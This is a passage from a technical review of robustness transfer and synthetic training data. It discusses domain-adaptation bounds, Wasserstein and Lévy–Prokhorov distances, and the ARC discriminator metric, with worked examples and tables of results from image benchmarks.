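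*On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of the same form without Wasserstein distances. The bound replaces 2K · W1 with the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers, in how much the two disagree under attack when the data move from source to target. It also adds sampling terms based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the disagreements between classifiers can fit random signs.

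For linear classifiers whose weights have a bounded ℓp norm with p between 1 and 2, they proved that an attack never lowers this complexity. The theorem only partly supports their conclusion that robustness is at least as hard to transfer as ordinary accuracy. For p above 2, the lower bound contains a negative term, so the complexity could fall. Also, a larger upper bound on the loss of robustness does not prove that the loss itself is larger.

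Their experiments test the claim more directly. They trained networks on one of five sets of digit images and tested them on the other four, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, SynthDigits of computer-made digits and USPS of handwritten digits from mail. Some results for adversarially trained networks, in per cent:

| Training set → test set | Ordinary accuracy on the training domain | Ordinary accuracy on the test domain | Robust accuracy on the training domain | Robust accuracy on the test domain |
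| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST → USPS | 99.0 | 59.7 | 98.3 | 38.8 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 99.0 | 19.4 | 98.3 | 14.6 |
| SynthDigits → SVHN | 95.6 | 64.1 | 84.8 | 17.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 76.2 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 46.6 |

Robust accuracy fell by more points than ordinary accuracy in 13 of the 20 pairs. All four pairs with SVHN as the source were exceptions, and in three of them robust accuracy rose. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on a harder source produces more robust features. A simpler factor may also contribute, since a network with a robust accuracy of 42.6% on its source data has fewer points to lose.

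They also argue that adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy on a new domain. It did for all four MNIST pairs. On USPS, for example, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 59.7%. But it helped in only half of the 20 pairs overall.

### Training for robustness without target labels

Adversarial training needs labels because the attacker has to know which answers are wrong. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with another bound. Apart from sampling error, the robust target error is at most the ordinary source error plus the largest sum of a divergence and twice the joint error λ that any allowed attack on the target inputs can produce. The divergence measures how well disagreements between two classifiers can separate the source inputs from the attacked target inputs.

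Computing λ requires target labels, unlike computing the source error or the divergence. Earlier methods mostly assumed λ was small. Wang and colleagues argue that it may be larger under attack and try to control it with pseudo-labels, which are a network's guesses at the target labels. Their method trains on the source labels and on attacked target images. The attack makes these images easier to tell from the source and harder to classify according to their pseudo-labels.

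They tested it on 46 source-target pairs at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The table gives average robust accuracy on the target under AutoAttack, in per cent. DART uses unperturbed source images in these runs.

| Benchmark | Adversarial training on the source | Adversarial training on the target with pseudo-labels | DART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits (20 pairs) | 61.7 | 68.6 | 74.4 |
| OfficeHome, everyday objects (12 pairs) | 29.9 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
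| PACS, photographs and drawings (12 pairs) | 47.0 | 69.6 | 72.6 |
| VisDA, synthetic and real images (2 pairs) | 28.5 | 69.6 | 71.3 |

Except on the digits, most of the improvement comes from using target images with pseudo-labels. DART adds at most 6 points. Removing the pseudo-label term from DART lowered performance by 13 to 19 points on the three pairs where Wang and colleagues tried it, and removing the divergence term lowered it by 3 to 22.

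In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a labelled validation set from the target, usually 20% of its images, to choose settings and decide when to update the pseudo-labels. They note that results like these are an upper limit on what to expect without such a set.

*TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) gives an inequality for pseudo-labels from a fixed teacher network. The student's robust error on the target is at most its rate of disagreement with the teacher under attack, plus the teacher's ordinary error. If the student keeps the teacher's answer under every allowed change for 90% of target images, and the teacher is right on 85%, the student's robust accuracy is at least 75%. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate the agreement rate, though an attack may overestimate it. Estimating the teacher's accuracy requires labels, but 400 labelled target images are enough for a standard error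 of about 1.8 percentage points. The same images would also allow a direct but rougher test of the student's robust accuracy.

Their own method, TAROT, combines pseudo-labels with a term that aligns source and target, and starts from a network with robust pre-training. They compared it with adversarial training on pseudo-labels alone, which also started from a robustly pre-trained network. Under AutoAttack, the average robust accuracy on OfficeHome at a radius of 16/255 was 46.8% for TAROT and 44.4% for pseudo-labels alone. On the synthetic-to-real task of VisDA at 8/255, both reached 37.8%. On VisDA's synthetic source images, however, TAROT reached 51.2% and pseudo-labels alone 24.1%. Alignment therefore preserved robustness on the source more than it improved robustness on the target.

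Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, describe a different method also called DART. It first trains an ordinary domain-adaptation network and freezes it as the teacher. A student network then learns to match the teacher's predictions on clean target images, even when the student's copies have been adversarially perturbed. Their bound adds the student's disagreement with the teacher to twice the teacher's target error, so it also contains a term that can't be computed without target labels.

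On Office-31, a set of images of office objects from three sources, one teacher had an accuracy of 88.9% on clean images and 36.0% under attack. Its student reached 88.5% on both. Combining domain adaptation with standard adversarial training gave 73.5% on clean images and 57.2% under attack. Huang and colleagues explain that without true labels, training a network to make the same predictions on clean and attacked images can reinforce its mistakes.

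The student's reported 88.5% accuracy under attack is probably too high. On one of the six tasks in that average, its accuracy was 92.0% on clean images and 92.8% under attack. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged, so the attack must have missed some errors. Huang and colleagues also tested on the same target images they had used, without labels, for robust training, so the average does not reflect any drop in accuracy on new images, such as the one Schmidt and colleagues found.

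## Why a small distance does not by itself make accuracy transfer

In the earlier example, accuracy fell to zero when two clusters swapped labels, because the labelling rule changed even though the inputs did not move. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, prove that a classifier can also be nearly optimal on synthetic data and wrong on almost every real input even when the synthetic and real data follow the same labelling rule and the Wasserstein distance between them is tiny.

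*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects older theorems with similar conclusions. In several, source and target share a labelling rule, but the learner's target error is still more likely than not to exceed one half. This can happen even when some available classifier does well on both domains, or when the two input distributions are close under a different measure of distance. Neither condition alone is enough for accuracy to transfer, but the two together are.

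### Three kinds of coverage

Odunlami and colleagues consider two classes and ask how much of the real distribution D the synthetic distribution Q covers.

In the first case, Q covers all of D. If no region is more than C times as probable under D as under Q, a classifier's error on real data is at most C times its error on synthetic data. Odunlami and colleagues show that training on n synthetic examples works as well as training on n real ones, up to a constant factor. Their bound on the excess error (the error above that of the best possible classifier) shrinks like n^(−1/4) if the network can fit the labelling rule, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples. If the probability ratio has no upper limit but its average square is finite, halving the bound takes 256 times as many.

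They tested this case on a disc of synthetic points that contained a ring of real ones. Over 100 training runs of each kind, the error fell at a similar rate with synthetic and real training data. With few examples, results from synthetic data varied much more, because sometimes hardly any synthetic points landed in the ring.

Image generators may not cover the real distribution, because real and generated images tend to lie on thin surfaces that may hardly overlap. Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, may give every image some probability, but C can still be very large. Sehwag and colleagues trained an 18-layer network that distinguished real CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model's images with 98.3% accuracy. Apart from sampling error, this implies that C is at least 29, so a synthetic error of 1% would guarantee only a real error below about 30%. For five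 of their six other generators the accuracy was 99.9%, which implies that C is at least 500, so the same synthetic error would guarantee nothing about the real error. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports that networks easily recognise the output of advanced diffusion models.

In the second case, Q gives zero probability to a region that contains some of the real inputs. A classifier that gives the best answer outside this region and the opposite of the best answer inside it has the lowest possible synthetic error and the highest possible error on the uncovered real inputs. If some network in the chosen family comes within ε of this classifier on both distributions, its errors are within ε of these two values. The worst case can therefore be worse for a more flexible family.

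In the third case, Q does not overlap D at all, so the reversed region can include every real input. More synthetic data does not help, because none of it falls in that region.

The Wasserstein distance can be as small as we like in this last case. Suppose the label is the sign of the input. The positive synthetic inputs are 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.00, and the negative ones are at the same distances below zero. Each real input lies 0.01 farther from zero than a synthetic one, so W1 is 0.01. A classifier rounds its input to the nearest hundredth, then outputs the correct sign if the number of hundredths is even and the opposite sign if it is odd. It is right on every synthetic input and wrong on every real one. Dividing all the inputs and the classifier's rounding unit by a thousand also divides W1 by a thousand, but leaves both accuracies unchanged.

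### Worst-case and ordinary networks

The theorems show that such classifiers exist, but not that training will find them. Odunlami and colleagues first tested ordinary training on a toy problem, gradually moving a disc of synthetic points away from the real ones. When they moved it across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the error on real data rose steeply to chance level. At a shift of about 0.225, the best runs were still optimal, while the worst already did no better than chance. When they moved the disc along the boundary, the typical error stayed well below chance level even after the two distributions had separated completely, though individual runs varied a lot.

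A more realistic test used eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs each. A vision-language model described each photograph, and the descriptions served as prompts for four image generators. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated all 10,400 photographs. HunyuanImage 3.0 needed so much compute that it recreated only 1,000, bringing the total to 32,200 generated images.

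They built the bad classifier by training a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error was as low as 0.5% on generated images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. They do not state in the paper's text which of the four generators either figure comes from.

We can picture a network that does this as having two parts. One classifies the animal, the other classifies the image as real or generated, and the network reverses the first part's answer whenever the second part classifies the image as real. If each part is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the network's error is about 2% on generated images and 98% on real ones. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that networks can distinguish real images from generated ones. If one network has both reported error rates on new images, the total variation distance between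 real and generated images is at least 0.9875.

Odunlami and colleagues say that a normal training run would almost certainly never produce such a network. They also trained 90 architectures from 14 families, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, only on generated images. For each generator, architectures with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a linear fit using error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real images (r² = 0.92).

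This is good evidence that synthetic error can help rank architectures, but weaker evidence of how large the real error will be. If every network had an error 20 points higher on real images than on generated ones, r² would still be 1. The 90 architectures also range from plain multilayer perceptrons to modern designs, and the correlation could be weaker among the few best, which are the ones an engineer would choose between.

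Odunlami and colleagues attribute the good typical behaviour to the inductive biases of neural networks, the kinds of function that their design and training favour. Why these biases work so well is still an open question.

### Why this does not contradict Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of Sehwag and colleagues limits the change in average robustness, and a classifier with 100% accuracy can have almost no robustness to lose. If it is wrong on every real input, its average robustness on the real distribution is zero. The theorem then gives

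Rob(h, Q) ≤ cwd(D, Q).

So if the distance is small, the classifier must be fragile on the synthetic data too. Each real input is misclassified and lies close to a synthetic input of the same class. In the example with hundredths, the nearest misclassified input is 0.005 from each synthetic input, and cwd is 0.01.

An attack on the synthetic inputs can reveal this fragility. Suppose cwd is 0.05 and a network is wrong on 99.25% of real inputs. The fixed-radius inequality then limits its robust accuracy on the synthetic data at radius 0.5 to about 11%, however high its ordinary accuracy is.

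Odunlami and colleagues write that no criterion computable from synthetic data can distinguish the bad classifier from the best one. This holds for error rates and any other statistic that uses only the classifier's answers on synthetic inputs. It may not hold for attacks, which start from a synthetic input but also try nearby points that the generator never produces, where the two classifiers can differ.

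They did not report the robustness of their deliberately built network, and we cannot infer it from the theorem. A picture generated from a description can show the same kind of bear as the original photograph but differ from it in nearly every pixel. If cwd is large for this reason, the network could be robust to small changes to generated images and still fail on real ones.

High robustness on the proxy can rule out a collapse in accuracy on real data when cwd is small, but low robustness does not prove that a classifier will fail on real data. Ordinary image networks have very little robustness, yet the errors of the 90 architectures on real and generated images rose and fell together.

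### Comparing inputs and comparing classes

The two papers also measure different distances. Odunlami and colleagues compare all synthetic inputs with all real inputs and assume that the same labeling rule applies to both. Sehwag and colleagues compare the inputs class by class and don't assume a common labeling rule.

Synthetic and real inputs labelled by the same rule can be close overall but far apart within each class. Suppose the rule labels inputs between 0 and 10 positive and all others negative. Half of the synthetic inputs are at −0.01 and half at 9.99, while half of the real inputs are at 0.01 and half at 10.01. Every synthetic input is then 0.02 from a real input of the opposite class, but about 10 from the nearest real input of its own class.

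A classifier that predicts the positive class for inputs above 5 classifies both synthetic inputs correctly and both real ones incorrectly. Unlike the classifier in the example with hundredths, it is also very robust on the synthetic data.

| | Example with hundredths | Inputs on either side of a class boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W1 between all inputs | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| cwd | 0.01 | 10 |
| Accuracy on synthetic data | 100% | 100% |
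| Average robustness on synthetic data | 0.005 | 5 |
| Accuracy on real data | 0% | 0% |

In the second example, a robustness test combined with the distance between all inputs would be falsely reassuring. The cwd correctly indicates the risk, because a distance of 10 is large enough for the average robustness of 5 to disappear.

### What a Lipschitz condition restores

The first example depends on an abrupt change in the classifier, and the second on an abrupt change in the labelling rule. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how fast either can change.

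They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the positive class divided by that of the negative class. Log-odds are zero when both classes are equally likely, and their sign gives the more likely label. Write f for the network's log-odds and f* for the true ones, and suppose that they change by at most L_f and L* per unit of distance. At a synthetic input x where the network gives the best label, let

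r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L_f, |f*(x)| / L* ).

Neither f nor f* can change sign in the ball of radius r(x) around x, so the network also gives the best label to every real input in that ball. Its excess error on real data is therefore at most the probability that a real input lies outside all such balls.

For example, suppose f(x) = 3 and L_f = 4, while f*(x) = 2 and L* = 5. The network's answer cannot change within a distance of 0.75, and the best label cannot change within 0.4, so the ball has a radius of 0.4. If balls like this one contain 90% of real inputs, the real error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most 10 percentage points. This bound holds even if no real input coincides with a synthetic one.

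The network's robustness at x is provably at least |f(x)|/L_f, so this guarantee is also based on robustness. The other ratio protects against cases like the second example, where the synthetic inputs lie so close to a class boundary that their balls do not reach any real input. An engineer can limit L_f during training but usually does not know f* or L*.

Odunlami and colleagues prove another bound that contains W1 directly. If the network matches the true class probabilities exactly on synthetic data, the excess error on real data is at most √(2L · W1), where L combines the Lipschitz constants of the network and the labelling rule. With L · W1 = 0.02, the bound allows an excess error of 20 percentage points. A smaller L_f reduces the Wasserstein term but may stop the network from fitting the synthetic data well, which can make the bound worse again. They recommend the version with balls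 because the square root makes this bound very pessimistic.

Other bounds for synthetic data also need a Lipschitz condition. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) uses one to obtain a W2 term in its bound for training on mixed real and synthetic data. In *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026) prove that a fixed classifier's average loss on mixed data approaches its average loss on real data as the class-by-class W1 distances go to zero. Their proof assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the input, which the error rate is not.

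The example with hundredths shows why "fixed" matters. If the gap between neighbouring real and synthetic inputs is s, W1 is s, but the loss must rise from 0 to 1 within that gap. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 1/s, so its product with W1 is at least 1. However close the distributions are, a new, steeper classifier can fail in the same way.

Shen and colleagues expected the constant in their bound to stay moderate because engineers regularise network weights, but Kumar and colleagues noted that it becomes extremely large in deep networks.

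Abeykoon and colleagues also compared two generators for tabular data in which some classes were rare. The one trained with a Wasserstein objective consistently produced data closer to the real classes, but training on those data did not reliably produce better classifiers. Simpler methods that repeat or interpolate real examples often did as well. A smaller distance tightens the bound on how much accuracy can be lost, but it does not determine which data will train the most accurate classifier.

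### A bound with local robustness

Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, use the classifier's own outputs to compare real and synthetic images. They divide the space of images into K regions and look only at regions that contain real training examples. Their bound on the average loss on real data is the average loss on synthetic data plus four further terms:

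- The discrepancy is the average difference between the classifier's outputs for a synthetic and a real training image from the same region.
- Local robustness is the average difference between its outputs for a training image and a random image from the same distribution and region. Lower values mean more robustness, and the bound includes it for both real and synthetic data.
- A correction applies if the real and synthetic examples are spread differently over the regions.
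- A sampling term shrinks as the numbers of real and synthetic examples grow.

A Lipschitz constant multiplies the discrepancy and local robustness. It describes how fast the loss changes with the classifier's output, so it does not grow when that output changes sharply with the input. Those sharp changes appear in the measured differences instead.

If every region contains one class, the deliberately built classifier of Odunlami and colleagues gives one answer for all synthetic images in a region and the opposite answer for all real images. Local robustness looks perfect on both, but the discrepancy is as large as it can be, so the failure shows up in the bound. Computing the discrepancy requires real images.

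Local robustness in this sense is an average over images that actually occur, but an attacker looks for the worst change, even if the resulting image is unlikely. A classifier can therefore do well on this average and still be easy to attack. If a region contains two equally common classes and the classifier confidently gives every image its correct label, the average difference between outputs is about 0.71 in ℓ2. Correct behaviour then counts as a lack of robustness in the bound, so the bound is useful only if most regions contain images of one class.

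The sampling term can also be large. Nguyen and colleagues trained on 16 real and 500 synthetic images per class, usually with twice as many regions as classes. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is about 55% of the largest possible loss. They acknowledge that the bound is not very tight when there are many regions.

Nguyen and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that penalises both the discrepancy and the lack of local robustness on synthetic images. Its average accuracy on ten datasets was 87.0%, compared with 86.3% for the best earlier method and 84.2% for training on the real images alone. They also tested the penalties separately on four datasets. The robustness penalty added 0.3 to 1.1 points on its own. Combined with the discrepancy penalty, it raised accuracy by a further 0.1 to 0.4 points on three datasets and lowered it by 0.5 points on the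 fourth. They call robustness very important for generalisation, but these effects are small, and they ran the full method with only one random seed.

### What to check before relying on a small distance

The bounds require an upper limit on the class-by-class distance, measured in the same norm as the attack. If only the distance between the overall input distributions is available, the engineer also needs evidence that few inputs lie near a true class boundary.

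The classifier's robustness on the proxy must also be large compared with this distance. A certificate is better evidence of this than an attack, which can miss narrow regions where the classifier's prediction changes.

Most ordinary networks will fail this test, and the engineer then has to rely on labelled real images that were not used in training. Ten would almost certainly be enough to detect a classifier that misclassifies 99.25% of real images, but distinguishing an error of 5% from one of 7% takes several hundred. The engineer can also use these images to measure how the classifier performs under attack on real data, which neither Odunlami and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues did.

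## Estimating the distance from samples with a robust discriminator

Theorem 1 uses the conditional Wasserstein distance (cwd), but an engineer can only estimate it from samples, using a fixed set of real images and as many generated ones as the available compute allows. The obvious method is to treat the samples as the full distributions and, within each class, pair real images with generated ones so that the average distance between paired images is as small as possible.

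Estimating the Wasserstein distance from samples works well in two or three dimensions but very badly for images. Sehwag and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute called ARC, which they compute from how well a network can tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both.

### Why W1 is hard to estimate

Suppose both samples come from the same distribution, so the true distance is 0. The estimate is still positive, because the points in one sample do not coincide with those in the other. If n points fill a d-dimensional cube of side 1, each occupies a volume of about 1/n. A cube of that volume has side n^(−1/d), so matched points from the two samples are typically about that far apart.

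For any distribution with a density on a bounded region in d > 2 dimensions, the expected W1 distance between the distribution and a sample of n points shrinks like n^(−1/d), up to a constant factor. At this rate, halving the distance takes 2^d times as many points, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions, about a million times in 20, and about 10^925 times in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace the rate to earlier work by Dudley. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) gives bounds that hold at every sample size.

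In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) computed W1 between pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional standard normal distribution, so the true distance was zero. They extrapolated to larger samples and estimated that bringing the computed distance down to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 points.

A volume calculation suggests that even this is optimistic. A random point from this distribution lies within r of a given location with probability at most r^20/(3.7 × 10^9). With 10,000 points in each sample, fewer than 1% of the points in one sample are within 1.5 of any point in the other, so the estimate is about 1.5 or more even though the true distance is 0. For an estimate of 0.1, at least half the points would need a partner within 0.2, which would require more than 10^23 points.

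More sophisticated estimators do not help much in general. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, prove that for every estimator there is a pair of distributions on the unit cube for which its expected error is at least a constant times (n log n)^(−1/d). They found an exception for distributions that differ only within a k-dimensional subspace, where k replaces d in the main term. But they give evidence that no fast algorithm can exploit this, and there is no obvious reason for a generator's faults to all lie in a few directions of pixel space.

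### How much a lower intrinsic dimension helps

Images fill only part of pixel space, and their intrinsic dimension is roughly how many numbers it takes to describe how they vary. Weed and Bach show that a dimension of this kind, rather than the number of pixels, sets the convergence rate. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from how quickly the distances to an image's nearest neighbours grow. Their estimates were 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they used, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each consist of 150,528 numbers.

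We need the dimension of each class for cwd. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) estimates it at about 16 to 34 for the bird and cat classes of CIFAR-10, again depending on the method. Other methods may give much higher values. The same paper cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 to 152 for single MNIST digits, whereas older methods gave about 14 for the whole dataset.

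CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Halving the error in the estimated distance takes 65,536 times as many, or about 330 million real images per class, if the dimension is 16, and about 86 trillion if it is 34. Generating more images does not reduce the error from the small real sample.

These figures may be too pessimistic for a rough estimate. Weed and Bach show that the error can fall much faster while n is small, for example if the data form tight clusters and the estimate only requires locating them. The slow rate begins when the estimate also requires resolving the shape of each cluster.

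In the dual form of W1, the best 1-Lipschitz function for two samples also fits chance differences between them, so the estimate is on average at least as large as the true W1. Theorem 1 still holds if the value used is too large, but its guarantee may then be vacuous.

Training a network to find the best 1-Lipschitz function has the opposite problem. Stanczuk and colleagues took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed the exact W1 between them, which was 41.21 in their pixel units. (If they drew both sets at random, all of this distance is sampling error.) They then trained networks on the same sets for 300,000 steps, as in a Wasserstein GAN. Corrected for the network's steepness, the estimate was about a tenth of the exact value.

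For images, the margin for sampling error in the domain-adaptation guarantee of Lee and Raginsky would have to be very large.

### Whether the bound is informative in pixel space

Even an exact value of cwd might be too large to be useful. Suppose a generator is perfect except that it makes every image brighter by 1/255, which is too little to see. The means of the two distributions then differ by √3072/255 ≈ 0.22 in ℓ2, and moving each image by this amount turns one distribution into the other, so cwd equals this distance. That is over 40% of the common ℓ2 perturbation radius of 0.5. The change in brightness probably has little effect on a robust classifier, but the bound must also hold for a classifier that depends only on brightness.

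Sehwag and colleagues also report the average pixel-space distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, which was between 8.96 and 10.10 for the seven generators they tested. These distances are measured to a finite sample, so they can overstate the distance between the distributions. A new real photograph may be just as far from its nearest neighbour in the sample. The figures therefore don't show that the bound is useless, even though they are much larger than a radius of 0.5. Nearest-neighbour distances can also understate the distance between the distributions. A generator that only repeats its training images has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0 to those images, although its W1 distance from the true distribution is positive.

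Comparing generators by the sample estimate of W1 can also favour the wrong one. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a small set of cluster centres, blurry averages of images, had a lower W1 distance from CIFAR-type data samples than real images did. The 20-dimensional normal distribution shows why. Two random points are about 6.2 apart on average, but a random point is only about 4.4 from the centre. With one point per sample, a generator that always outputs the centre therefore gets a lower estimated W1 on average than a perfect generator.

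So it is still unknown whether the cwd of a good image generator is smaller than the average robustness of a good classifier, which is necessary for Theorem 1 to give any guarantee.

### How to compute ARC

A discriminator is a classifier that labels images as real or generated. Ordinary discriminators are almost perfectly accurate on nearly every generator, so their accuracy is a poor measure of the distance between the real and generated distributions. Sehwag and colleagues make the task harder by letting an attacker change every image. If the two distributions are close, small changes can make their images indistinguishable.

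The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a perturbation radius ε and adversarially train a discriminator against changes of up to that size.
2. Measure its robust accuracy on new images, half of them real and half generated.
3. Repeat this for other radii and plot robust accuracy against ε.
4. Take the area between this curve and the 50% line.

In theory, ARC uses the best possible discriminator at each radius. Write Racc(σ, ε) for the robust accuracy of a discriminator σ, and Racc*(ε) for its maximum over all discriminators. Then

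ARC(D, Q) = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of ( Racc*(ε) − 1/2 ) dε.

Sehwag and colleagues write "min" in the definition of Racc*, but their description and proof both require the maximum. The integrand is never negative, because a discriminator that always answers "real" is right half the time under any attack.

Suppose every real image is at one point and every generated image is at another, a distance r away. If ε is below r/2, the attacker cannot make the two look alike, and the best discriminator is always right. If ε is at least r/2, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where any answer is wrong for one of them, so accuracy drops to 50%. The area is a rectangle of height 1/2 and width r/2, so ARC = r/4. W1 is r, which equals 4 · ARC here.

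### Why cwd is at least 4 · ARC

Theorem 2 of Sehwag and colleagues says that, with equal class proportions,

cwd(D, Q) ≥ 4 · ARC(D, Q).

The proof applies the midpoint attack to every pair in a transport plan.

1. Draw a real image x and a generated image z of the same class from the optimal coupling.
2. If they are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, which is within ε of each. The discriminator gives one answer there, so it fails on x or on z.
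3. If they are more than 2ε apart, the discriminator may be right on both.
4. The robust accuracy of any discriminator is therefore at most 1/2 + (1/2) · Pr[ d(x, z) > 2ε ].
5. Subtract 1/2 and integrate over ε. Substituting t = 2ε gives ARC ≤ (1/4) ∫ Pr[ d(x, z) > t ] dt. The integral of these probabilities is the mean of d(x, z), which is cwd.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that 4 · ARC equals cwd for point masses, and also when the real and generated images of each class are distributed uniformly on two concentric spheres.

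The bound can also be very loose. Suppose there is one class, with real inputs uniformly distributed over the integers 0 to 99 and generated inputs over 1 to 100. The means differ by 1, and moving every real input up by 1 gives the generated distribution, so cwd is 1. For ε below 1/2, a discriminator can recognise only 0 as real and 100 as generated, so its accuracy is 50.5%. From ε = 1/2 onwards, the attacker can move each real input and its generated neighbour to their midpoint, so accuracy is 50%. ARC is therefore 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and 4 · ARC is 0.01, a hundredth of cwd.

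In this example, a classifier's average robustness can drop by the full distance. If its only errors lie below −1, its average robustness is exactly 1 lower on the real inputs than on the generated ones. So a large ARC proves that cwd is large, but a small ARC doesn't limit how much robustness a classifier can lose.

### Robust classification as a transport problem

The inequality in step 4 becomes an equality for the best discriminator if we use the best coupling at each radius and drop the restriction to pairs within a class. This follows from a theorem in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019). Suppose two classes are equally common, and a pair of points, one from each class, has value 1 if the attacker cannot make them indistinguishable and 0 otherwise. The smallest average value under any transport plan between the classes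 equals 1 minus twice the lowest robust error of any classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives a similar result in which the best attack is itself a transport plan.

With "real" and "generated" as the two classes, the smallest average charge is the Lévy–Prokhorov distance LP_2ε between all real and all generated inputs. Therefore

Racc*(ε) = 1/2 + (1/2) · LP_2ε(D, Q), and 4 · ARC = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of LP_t(D, Q) dt.

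W1 is the average distance under a single coupling, whereas ARC can use a different coupling at each radius. This explains the gap in the example with 100 inputs, where keeping 99 in place is best at small radii and shifting every input by 1 is best at larger ones.

The formula also makes single points on the discriminator's curve useful. The fixed-radius inequality subtracts a class-by-class Lévy–Prokhorov term from robust accuracy, and this term is at least as large as the distance between the proxy and target inputs when classes are ignored. If a discriminator has a robust accuracy of 60% at radius 0.125, LP_0.25 is at least 0.2. An engineer who tests a classifier on the proxy with an extra radius of 0.25 must then allow for a loss of at least 20 percentage points on the target.

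Bhagoji and colleagues computed the best possible robust accuracy on a sample by matching images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes and marked two images from different classes as indistinguishable if they were at most twice the perturbation radius apart. They then found the largest set of such pairs in which no image appears twice. Adversarially trained networks did worse than this optimum, and the gap grew with the radius. Beyond an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, robust training no longer converged. If discriminators fall short in the same way, the measured ARC may be far below the ideal one.

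Part of that gap probably comes from the small sample, though. A classifier that memorises 4,000 images and labels a ball around each is very robust on those images, because they are far apart, but new images may fall between the balls. Computing ARC by matching would have the same fault as the sample estimate of W1, since two samples of real images would look easy to tell apart. Testing a trained discriminator on new images avoids this, because if both sets come from the same distribution, its expected robust accuracy is at most 50%, however well it has memorised the training images.

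### The test on seven generators

Sehwag and colleagues tested whether ARC predicts which generator is most useful for robust training. For each of seven CIFAR-10 generators, they adversarially trained an 18-layer network on a million generated images alone and measured its robust accuracy on real test images. One generator, DDPM, is a diffusion model, and the other six are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a discriminator.

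For ARC, they trained discriminators with the same 18-layer architecture and combined the results of three runs. They compared ARC with two standard scores for generated images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes real and generated images through a network trained on ImageNet, fits a normal distribution to the features of each set, and takes the squared W2 distance between the two fits, so lower is better. The Inception Score uses only the generated images and increases with recognisable content and variety, so higher is better.

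| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images (%) | ARC | FID | Inception Score | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM | 53.1 | 0.06 | 3.17 | 9.46 | Separate classifier |
| StyleGAN | 45.0 | 0.32 | 2.92 | 10.24 | Generator |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5 | 1.09 | 12.96 | 8.34 | Separate classifier |
| E2GAN | 39.6 | 1.19 | 11.26 | 8.51 | Separate classifier |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7 | 1.30 | 4.30 | 9.17 | Generator |
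| NDA | 33.4 | 1.43 | 12.61 | 8.47 | Generator |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4 | 1.55 | 4.61 | 9.16 | Generator |

ARC ranked all seven generative models in the correct order, which a random ordering would do with probability 1 in 5,040. FID and the Inception Score both ranked StyleGAN first and WGAN-ALP last. Each misplaced models by 1.7 places on average, only slightly better than the 2.3 expected from a random ordering. When FID used features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, its average error rose to 2.6 places.

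The exact match overstates how precise ARC is. The robust accuracies of DiffCrBigGAN and NDA differ by 0.3 points, while each has a standard error of about 0.5 points with 10,000 test images. ARC also predicts the order of the robust accuracies better than the size of the gaps between them. Robust accuracy falls by 1.5 points from StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP, where ARC more than triples, but by 3.9 points from WGAN-ALP to E2GAN, where ARC rises by less than a tenth.

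The ARC values in the table are probably in units of 1/255. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ARC could not exceed 0.25, because an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey. If the units are 1/255, cwd in ℓ∞ is at least 6.2/255 for DiffBigGAN, not far below the usual attack radius of 8/255, and at least 0.24/255 for DDPM. Both bounds assume that the attacks found nearly all of the discriminators' errors, because missed errors inflate the measured area. For DDPM, the true cwd could be many times the lower bound.

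### The effect of labels on the ranking

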